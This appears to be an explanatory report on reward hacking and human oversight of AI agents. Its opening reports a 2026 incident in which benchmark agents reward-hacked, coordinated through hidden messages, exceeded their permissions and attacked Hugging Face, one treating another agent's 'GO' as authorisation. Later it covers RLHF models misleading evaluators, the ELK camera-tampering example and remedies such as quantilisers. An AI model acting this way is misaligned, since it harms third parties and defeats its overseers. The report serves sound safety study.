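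Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed during the incident were among those 198. Agents also reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

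Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out an investigation at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

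| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents, during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and its repairs happen to erase the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in the restarted tests begin exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
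| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The attack on Hugging Face wound down around 12 and 13 July, about six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover it. By then the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own networks. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

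OpenAI could have stopped the tests on any of those days, but like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, the people in charge didn't know they needed to. Although one team had seen warning signs in late May, the managers who handled the July outage didn't understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

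OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, revoked credentials and locked away the model that had driven most of the attack. The damage to customers seems to have been limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to this kind of test. But some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset, and deleting that copy wouldn't make the data secret again.

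METR found that within hours of first exchanging messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the specified weakness. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they didn't think this was enough and went on to attack another company. The attack did not improve their score, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

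The incident therefore combined all three kinds of failure. The agents tried to get a passing score without doing the task, which is reward hacking. They were mistaken about the scorer. They also exceeded their permission, and many said so in their reasoning. One hesitated to run unauthorised programs on Hugging Face's servers, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part.

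This combination complicates the usual advice to fix the score. The real scorer would accept a flag obtained by cheating, and adding the missing check would have fixed that. But the agents already believed the check was there, which led them to look for ways around it. When an agent reasons about how people will judge it, the score it expects can matter as much as the score it will get.

OpenAI says a primary driver of the incident was agents looking up solutions online, while METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI also describes agents that already had the flag and kept going because of the scorer.

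Neither account is complete. METR's team spent six days on site and focused on 7 to 13 July, so it didn't examine the earlier training or OpenAI's response. It had about 1,300 very long agent records to read and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

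### What case records leave out

The user reports can't establish a failure rate, because they don't show how many jobs agents did or what share of failures people posted about. If people posted about one in ten severe failures and agents had done 100 million jobs, the 121 severe reports would imply one severe failure in about 83,000 jobs. If people posted about only one in a thousand and agents had done 10 million jobs, the rate would be about one in 83. Transluce's study of coding agents is more useful for estimating a rate, because it examined a set of work records that included successful jobs.

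Most cases also lack a comparison showing what would have happened otherwise. People delete live databases too, and Lemkin's case can't show whether agents do so more often. The Hugging Face incident contains one useful comparison. The never-solved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of those the agents discussed, which fits the results of ImpossibleBench and suggests that impossible tasks helped cause the behaviour. Agents probably also worked longest on the hardest tasks, so part of the difference may come from having more time to find the messages.

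OpenAI later ran its own test and found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This suggests that the unusual test conditions contributed a great deal to the behaviour. However, the result comes from OpenAI and favours its own safeguards, and a hundredfold reduction could still leave a serious risk if an agent runs often enough.

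The records can be unreliable even about basic facts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, lists the boat race as a post-deployment incident, although it was a laboratory experiment with a video game. Anyone counting entries by category would therefore include it among failures in real use.

Cases that nobody noticed are missing from the record, and they are likely to differ from the reported ones. Users usually notice a wiped database, but they may accept a weakened test or an invented figure as good work and so have nothing to report. Collections of complaints therefore probably contain too many destructive accidents and too few successful deceptions. OpenAI failed to recognise even the Hugging Face attack for over a week, although hundreds of agents took part.

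## Tests of whether people catch a bad action in time

A person can check what an AI system does before, during or after the action. Checking afterwards is too late to prevent an irreversible outcome. Checking beforehand seems safest because the person doesn't have to react while the action is under way, but the off-switch game's argument for doing so depends on the person being able to tell a good action from a bad one.

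### Approving one action at a time

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these requests. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

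The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers stopped.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default on most of its plans, and it has a commercial interest in customers letting its agent work longer without pausing. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for an engineer about to make one important change to a live system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

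Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. It explains less well why testers approved 83% of dangerous commands early on, unless they already had a habit of clicking "yes" from their own work. Asking testers for approval less often might therefore not have helped much in this experiment.

People may miss bad actions partly because approval prompts leave out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (a few had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Because all the reports describe failures, they can't show how often users stopped a harmful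 action.

Even a perfectly clear prompt may not be enough, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. If two deletions together destroy a file and its backup, each can look harmless to a reviewer who sees only that one.

Refusing a request may not stop a bad action either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. That is useful if the user objected only to the method, but a user who objected to the purpose may have to recognise it again in a different form. A reviewer with an independent 50% chance of catching each version would catch four in a row only about 6% of the time.

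*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found little sign that they take more care when more is at stake. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than others to approve actions without close review, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

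These are self-reports from a sample that Wu and colleagues did not intend to be representative, and they don't show why the groups differ. For instance, developers in safety-critical work may have other safeguards that make a prompt seem less important. But a designer can't assume that a reviewer will pay attention just because the action is irreversible.

### Judging answers trained to win approval

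Nobody had optimised the commands in Anthropic's experiment to get past the testers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training rewards a model for answers that people approve of. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means optimising a language model against a reward model.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

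For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of answers to such questions and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest available tests. They chose simple tests because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

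| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before training | After | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share of answers that were correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance on two-choice questions.

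The trained reading model invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing, and it argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing, and wrong programs passed the tests they wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. A wrong program from the untrained model passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

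Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness itself. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward is the likely cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

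The experiment is strong evidence about hurried review but weaker evidence about careful review. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument, whereas someone approving a single irreversible action could take days. The models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters each. The programming reward only imitated human approval, though it matched evaluators' judgements nearly as well as they matched one another's.

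The problem is likely to occur elsewhere because approval is itself a proxy. It depends on how an action looks to the reviewer, while the intended goal depends on what the action does. Suppose a reviewer rates plans out of ten. Sound plans have visible drawbacks and score at most eight, but one plan in 1,000 has a serious fault that its description doesn't reveal, and it scores nine. A reviewer who sees one plan at random has a 0.1% chance of getting a faulty one. If a system generates 1,000 plans and submits the one it correctly predicts the reviewer will rate highest, the chance that the submitted plan is faulty is 63%.

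A search can favour faults that the reviewer misses even if the system has no wish to deceive anyone. More careful review makes these hidden faults rarer, but the search then favours whichever ones the reviewer still misses.

### Approving a plan from its predicted results

A reviewer could ignore the arguments for a plan and look at a forecast of its results instead. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain how this can fail too.

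An AI system controls a vault's machinery and has to protect the diamond inside from thieves. It considers many sequences of actions, most of them too complicated for a person to follow. For each one, a trained model predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People judge some of the predicted images, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted images the second model rates highest.

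One sequence of actions might catch the thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both lead to images of a diamond on its pedestal, so a person looking at those images has no reason to prefer the first. The forecast is accurate, because the camera will show a diamond in either case. The measurement is at fault, as it was when the simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

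Adding cameras would make it harder to fool them all. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might still succeed. They also think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Developers would prefer to ask the prediction model. To predict the picture in front of the camera, the model must in some sense have represented the picture being put there. They could train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" reports what the model has inferred about the vault, and a "human simulator" reports what a person would believe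 after seeing the images and the actions.

| Case | Camera image | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A plan hides the theft from people | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training can include the first two cases but not the third, because people would answer the third incorrectly. If the training data contained such mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, which copies them.

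Christiano and colleagues call the vault a simplified caricature, and it is not evidence that real systems behave like this. They reject a training strategy if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails. A real model might well learn to translate directly, since that may be the more natural way to answer. But a person relying on a model's answers for one irreversible plan couldn't tell which kind of reporter they had by testing it on easy questions.

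Some other researchers hoped that extra sensors or experiments would expose tampering, or that hidden tampering would resemble the obvious kind. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes cases in which the center thinks neither would happen. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera and checking whether the same reason accounts for the image that a new plan would produce. A plan that faked the image to hide a theft would fail this check. A safe but unfamiliar plan might fail it too, which would be acceptable if the person had time to wait.

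### Whether reviewing whole plans works better

Critics of constant permission prompts argue that people would do better with fewer, more informative decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems, including the coding agent Devin, in which the user approves a plan instead of every step. Most permission prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line, whereas a plan can include the reason for the command.

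Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but the rates don't measure how many bad plans they catch. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and approving 97% of prompts could be right if 97% of the commands were safe. To compare the two kinds of review, researchers would have to insert faults into some plans and count how many people noticed, as Anthropic did with commands.

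Wu and colleagues' survey gives some indirect support. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check, or because careful people both inspect diffs and review commands closely. But when developers reviewed code that agents had written, 55% found large changes difficult, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

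A whole-plan review wouldn't have to be very good to beat the prompts in Anthropic's experiment, but the plan would have to show the dangerous step. Suppose reviewers notice half of the dangerous steps that a plan mentions. If plans mention every dangerous step, reviewers catch 50%, far more than the testers did. If plans mention only a quarter of the dangerous steps, because the agent chooses most of its commands later, reviewers catch 12.5%, slightly fewer than the testers did.

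A user could approve the plan first and then only the steps that can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts could show whether the user could recover from an action. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so a job of 500 actions might need about four prompts after the plan is approved. The user would then have time to examine each one properly, provided that the software correctly identified the irreversible actions.

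### Stopping an action that has begun

To stop a bad action already under way, people have to notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the damage is complete. The trading firm Knight Capital failed to do this in 2012, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later published a detailed account. Knight's software was faulty automation rather than an optimiser, since it wasn't searching for anything, but the case shows how people can run out of time to respond.

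According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight was updating a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched it on. The old function no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded, so it kept trading after an order was filled.

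| Time on 1 August 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 | Knight's system sends staff the first of 97 emails that mention an error in the old function |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the faulty server begins sending repeated orders |
| Soon after 9:30 | Senior staff see large holdings building up in one account |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause, and one attempted repair makes the problem worse |
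| After about 45 minutes | The orders stop |

The program made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the orders continued.

The staff had almost an hour and a half of warning by email before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. After the opening, staff quickly noticed the growing holdings but took much longer to decide what to do. The account combined holdings from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

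They tried to diagnose the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function as well. They could have disconnected the program without knowing the cause, although that would have interrupted customers' legitimate orders. If they had agreed beforehand on a rule for when to disconnect it, they would not have had to weigh that disruption while the losses mounted.

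Knight had a $2 million limit on the account, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. By the end, Knight's unwanted holdings came to about $6.65 billion. At the average rate those holdings grew, the account would have passed the limit in under a second, so a person watching the screen could not have enforced it.

The SEC's account comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The incident may be a relatively easy case for human oversight, because Knight's holdings looked wrong on a screen, whereas specification gaming often looks like success, and because the program didn't search for a way around staff when they intervened.

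Figures from ordinary use are weak evidence about emergencies of this kind. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users give agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Most interruptions may not concern danger. The most common reason Anthropic found was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and only 34% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they stepped in because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Some agents also stop on their own to ask a question, but this helps only if they recognise that they should.

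### What review afterwards can still do

After an action has finished, people may be able to repair the damage, compensate those it harmed or learn from it. Repair requires a surviving backup or spare, compensation requires a victim whom money can still help, and learning requires a record of what happened and another chance to use the lesson.

Knight could sell the shares it hadn't meant to buy, but only at a loss that left it short of capital. Its trades had also moved the market. In 37 stocks they made up more than half of the trading, and the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones. A trader who got a worse price can in principle recover the loss, but only if someone can work out what the price would otherwise have been.

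The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges. It was the first case brought under a rule the SEC had adopted in 2010 to control the risks of automated trading. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and safeguards. These measures could protect the market from a repeat, but they couldn't reverse the trades.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without considering whether others could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for making only changes that would prevent the same problem from recurring.

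Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their coding agents' actions, so many users would have little to learn from after an accident. A good log would help the next person with a similar task, but it can't bring back a life or make published secrets private again, and the person whose single attempt failed may have no use for the lesson.

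## Remedies that change the objective or limit the search

Some remedies are meant to keep a system from choosing a bad action, either by making it less certain of its written objective or by restricting its search. Human review, by contrast, is meant to catch a bad action after the system has chosen it.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) therefore propose, in *Inverse Reward Design*, that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it.

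In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that maximises it may drive straight in. But Alice tested the reward only in places without lava, where a reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour. The robot should therefore conclude that it doesn't know whether she meant to penalise lava.

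In the mathematical version, the probability that a designer who wants reward w writes a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(β × V),

where V is how well the proxy's behaviour in the training environment scores under w, and β is how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for w. Because the training environment contains no lava, this evidence leaves the robot's initial beliefs about lava unchanged.

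Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava square, while a long route takes 10 steps and avoids it. The robot thinks crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10.

| Value of crossing lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 10 |
| 0 | 16 | 10 |
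| +10 | 26 | 10 |
| Average | 16 | 10 |
| Worst case | 6 | 10 |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the candidates takes the short route, just as it would with a single known reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of candidate rewards and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes variants of this step, such as comparing each state's reward with a baseline state's reward.

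The tests used small simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method worked less well when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because this made it harder to infer which rewards Alice might have meant.

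The method also reduced reward hacking. In one test, two sensors had always agreed during training, but lava then produced a reading like the target's on one and like grass's on the other. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

Planning for the worst case requires a neutral reference point, since rewards are only meaningful relative to each other. If the designer assigns "stay where you are" a value of zero under every candidate reward, the robot will stay put unless another plan scores above zero under all of them. Staying put is sensible near lava but not in Yudkowsky's burning building, where doing nothing may also be fatal.

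Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. When the robot has only one attempt at an objective, every useful plan may include something the designer never tested, and the robot may then refuse them all.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour, including instructions, corrections and answers to questions. It has a reason to ask before acting, because understanding the goal better helps the machine achieve it. The off-switch game is a simple example.

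Inverse reward design learns from an already written reward, while in an assistance game the machine can keep gathering evidence until it commits to an action. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) notes that assistance games require strong assumptions about human rationality. For example, a machine that interprets silence as approval will draw the wrong conclusion from a person who hasn't noticed a problem.

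Both methods also need the right goal to be among those the machine considers. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's initial probability by how well it explains the evidence, so a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero. If the robot in the lava example had considered only the values 0 and +10, the short route's worst case would have been 16, and the robot would have driven into the lava despite planning cautiously.

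Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the candidate reward functions include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, for instance, a weighted sum of those values probably couldn't express what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that Bayesian inference over the candidates be feasible, which doesn't ensure that the right one is among them.

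If a machine doesn't consider the right goal, more evidence can make it more dangerous. Suppose it considers only two goals, both wrong, and each choice the person makes is 1.5 times as likely under one as under the other. If the machine starts out undecided, after 20 choices it will be 99.97% sure of the better-fitting wrong goal. It will then have little reason to ask anything else, and in the off-switch game a machine this confident may overrule the person.

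Language models could list many things that people care about, such as protecting pets, protecting neighbours and avoiding burns. This would make an omission less likely, but a person with a single attempt still couldn't confirm that the list was complete.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

A quantiliser leaves the objective unchanged and limits the search. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. According to MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it behaves more and more like a maximiser.

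The method limits expected harm even if the score is badly wrong. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by a factor of 1/q so that their probabilities add up to 1. No action's probability can grow by more than that, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

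expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

Suppose 1 in 10 million of the things people would try in the burning building would cause an explosion. With q = 0.01, the risk of an explosion is at most 100 times as high, or 1 in 100,000. The risk reaches this limit if the score puts every explosion in the top 1%, as a score based on the mother's distance from the building might.

Suppose also that 1 in 10 base actions leads to a safe rescue, and that these rank directly below the explosions. Rescues then fill the rest of the top 1%, so the quantiliser rescues the mother 99.999% of the time. A maximiser with the same score and possible actions would always cause an explosion.

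Choosing the best of 100 samples, like using a 1% quantiliser, makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, but the quantiliser scores higher on average. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, considers Taylor's general proof of this advantage the most important part of her work. If all that is known about the hidden costs is that their average under the base distribution is within some limit, no other method can achieve a higher score with the same worst-case guarantee.

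A quantiliser could also choose a plan that builds a maximiser to do the job. MIRI replies that this is unlikely if such plans are rare in the base distribution. If they made up one in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one.

A person can approximate a quantiliser by generating 10,000 plans with a trained language model, ranking them and choosing one at random from the best 100. Directly training a system to behave like a quantiliser is harder, and is an open problem according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

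### One decision or many

The guarantee is most useful for a single action. Over 1,000 separate decisions, each with a risk of up to 1 in 100,000, the total risk could reach about 1%.

The risk can grow much faster if a disaster requires several steps. Suppose it takes five unusual steps, and a person would take each one 1% of the time, independently of the others. A person would take all five once in 10 billion attempts. But a quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chooses one step at a time might take each of them with certainty, if each is the highest-scoring option when it comes up.

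The guarantee holds if the quantiliser chooses a complete plan instead. The five-step disaster would then have a probability of at most 1 in 100 million. This suits a one-shot objective if someone can supply a base distribution of complete plans and the system follows the chosen plan without searching again.

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* gives the example of a quantiliser that trades stocks every day, where correlations between days could make the total harm much worse. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions but assumes a form of independence between costs.

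### When success is rarer than disaster

A quantiliser can also make success at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If success has a base rate of w, q must be no larger than about w to make success nearly certain. For disasters with a base rate of d, the upper bound on their probability is then at least about d/w.

| Success rate in the base distribution | Disaster rate in the base distribution | Largest q that allows near-certain success | Limit on the chance of disaster |
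|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | None |

In the last row, d/w is 100, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. If explosions also score higher than rescues, they fill the entire top fraction and the quantiliser always causes an explosion. Keeping q at 0.01 would avoid this, but then the chance of success would be at most 1 in 10 million.

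Quantilisers suit tasks that people sometimes complete, such as getting somebody out of a burning house. They are much less useful for unprecedented tasks, which may be the ones people want a powerful optimiser to do.

The disaster rate is also hard to measure. If 1,000 recorded plans contain no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). With q = 0.01, the upper bound on the chance of disaster would then be 30%. To justify a figure like 1 in 10 million, people usually need to understand why ordinary actions are safe, because they can't observe enough of them.

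### How quantilisers performed in tests

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the true value of an action into its written score and a hidden part the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −k across the actions people take, a quantiliser's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. A smaller q usually raises the score, but it also raises the possible hidden loss.

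If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, this guarantee disappears, and only copying the base distribution has a guarantee. Suppose half of the things people do have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 100. People's behaviour looks harmless on average, but a quantiliser might select only from the harmful half.

Carey tested the method in three simulations, using recordings of people playing.

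| Simulation | Proxy | What the maximiser did | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish | 901 |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points | 380 |

The quantilisers did better on the true objective than the maximiser in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Pinball.

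Small samples may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games. The guarantee also applies to an exact quantiliser, and Carey's systems only approximated one. On this evidence, quantilising protects against a bad proxy better than maximising does, but often does no better than copying people.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty also keeps a system near a base distribution, but it doesn't cap the probability of each action. The system maximises its average score minus λ times the KL divergence, where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. The best policy under this rule gives action a a probability proportional to

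D(a) × exp(U(a)/λ),

where U(a) is the action's score. An action with a high enough score can therefore become likely however rare it originally was.

Suppose an explosion has a base rate of 1 in 10 million and every other action has the same score.

| Explosion's score advantage | Chance of an explosion with a KL penalty | With a quantiliser, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10λ | 0.2% | At most 0.001% |
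| 20λ | 98% | At most 0.001% |

The penalty works well if no action has an enormous score. Otherwise, it is vulnerable to the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues analysed.

Other ways of combining imitation with a score have a similar weakness. *When to use quantilization* explains that a system whose score includes a bonus for human-like actions may still settle on a single action. If the possible actions form a continuous range, a person has essentially no chance of taking that exact action, so data about average human losses can't put a limit on the harm that action does.

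### Stopping early

A developer can also limit optimisation by stopping it early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, early stopping had the same effect on the true score as a KL penalty. But it is hard to know when to stop without seeing the true score.

Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to derive a stopping rule. They represent a policy as a point in a many-dimensional space, with coordinates that record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward function corresponds to a direction in that space, and moving the point in any direction less than 90° from that one increases the reward.

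Suppose the true reward's direction is at most θ away from the proxy's. A training step at an angle α to the proxy is then at most α + θ away from the true reward's direction. The true reward can't fall as long as

α + θ < 90°.

Early training steps can follow the proxy closely. Later, the policy reaches the limits of what is possible in its environment and can improve its proxy score only by moving along those limits, so α grows. If θ is 30°, training should stop once α reaches 60°.

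The rule is cautious because it stops training as soon as *some* reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. Its safety depends on the estimate of θ. If the real angle were 45°, the true reward could start falling once α passed 45°, well before the rule stopped training.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble uses several models to score each action, on the assumption that their scores will differ for actions unlike those they were trained on. The system can then use the lowest score or subtract a penalty based on how much the scores differ. Conservative objective models also guard against scores that are too high, but they do so by lowering the scores of actions that a search tends to find.

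Ensembles work best when the models make different mistakes. If each of five models independently approves 10% of dangerous plans, all five will approve about one dangerous plan in 100,000. If half of each model's mistakes come from a flaw that all five share, all five will approve about one in 20. Models trained on the same human judgements may well share such flaws.

Liu and colleagues' method trains against the worst true reward that has an assumed correlation r with the proxy. They compared it with an ensemble on a language-model task. The ensemble improved only slightly on the original model's true reward, and its worst-case result was lower than their method's.

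The choice of r strongly affects the weight on unfamiliar behaviour relative to the proxy score. This weight is √(1 − r²)/r, which is 3.2 when r is 0.3 and 0.48 when r is 0.9. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for a traffic simulation and 0.9 for an insulin simulation. They could do this without looking at the true reward, but the method doesn't reveal the actual correlation in a new task.

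They also found that an earlier method sometimes took actions its reference policy never took, because its program for detecting unfamiliar behaviour had too little training. Training the program longer reduced this. However, their worst-case scores exclude runs with such actions, which they report separately. Those runs could be the most dangerous, because the correlation gives no information about actions the reference policy never takes.

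Singha's method uses disagreement among people as well as among models. It divides an action's estimated value μ by

1 + λ × (α × σₘ + β × σₕ),

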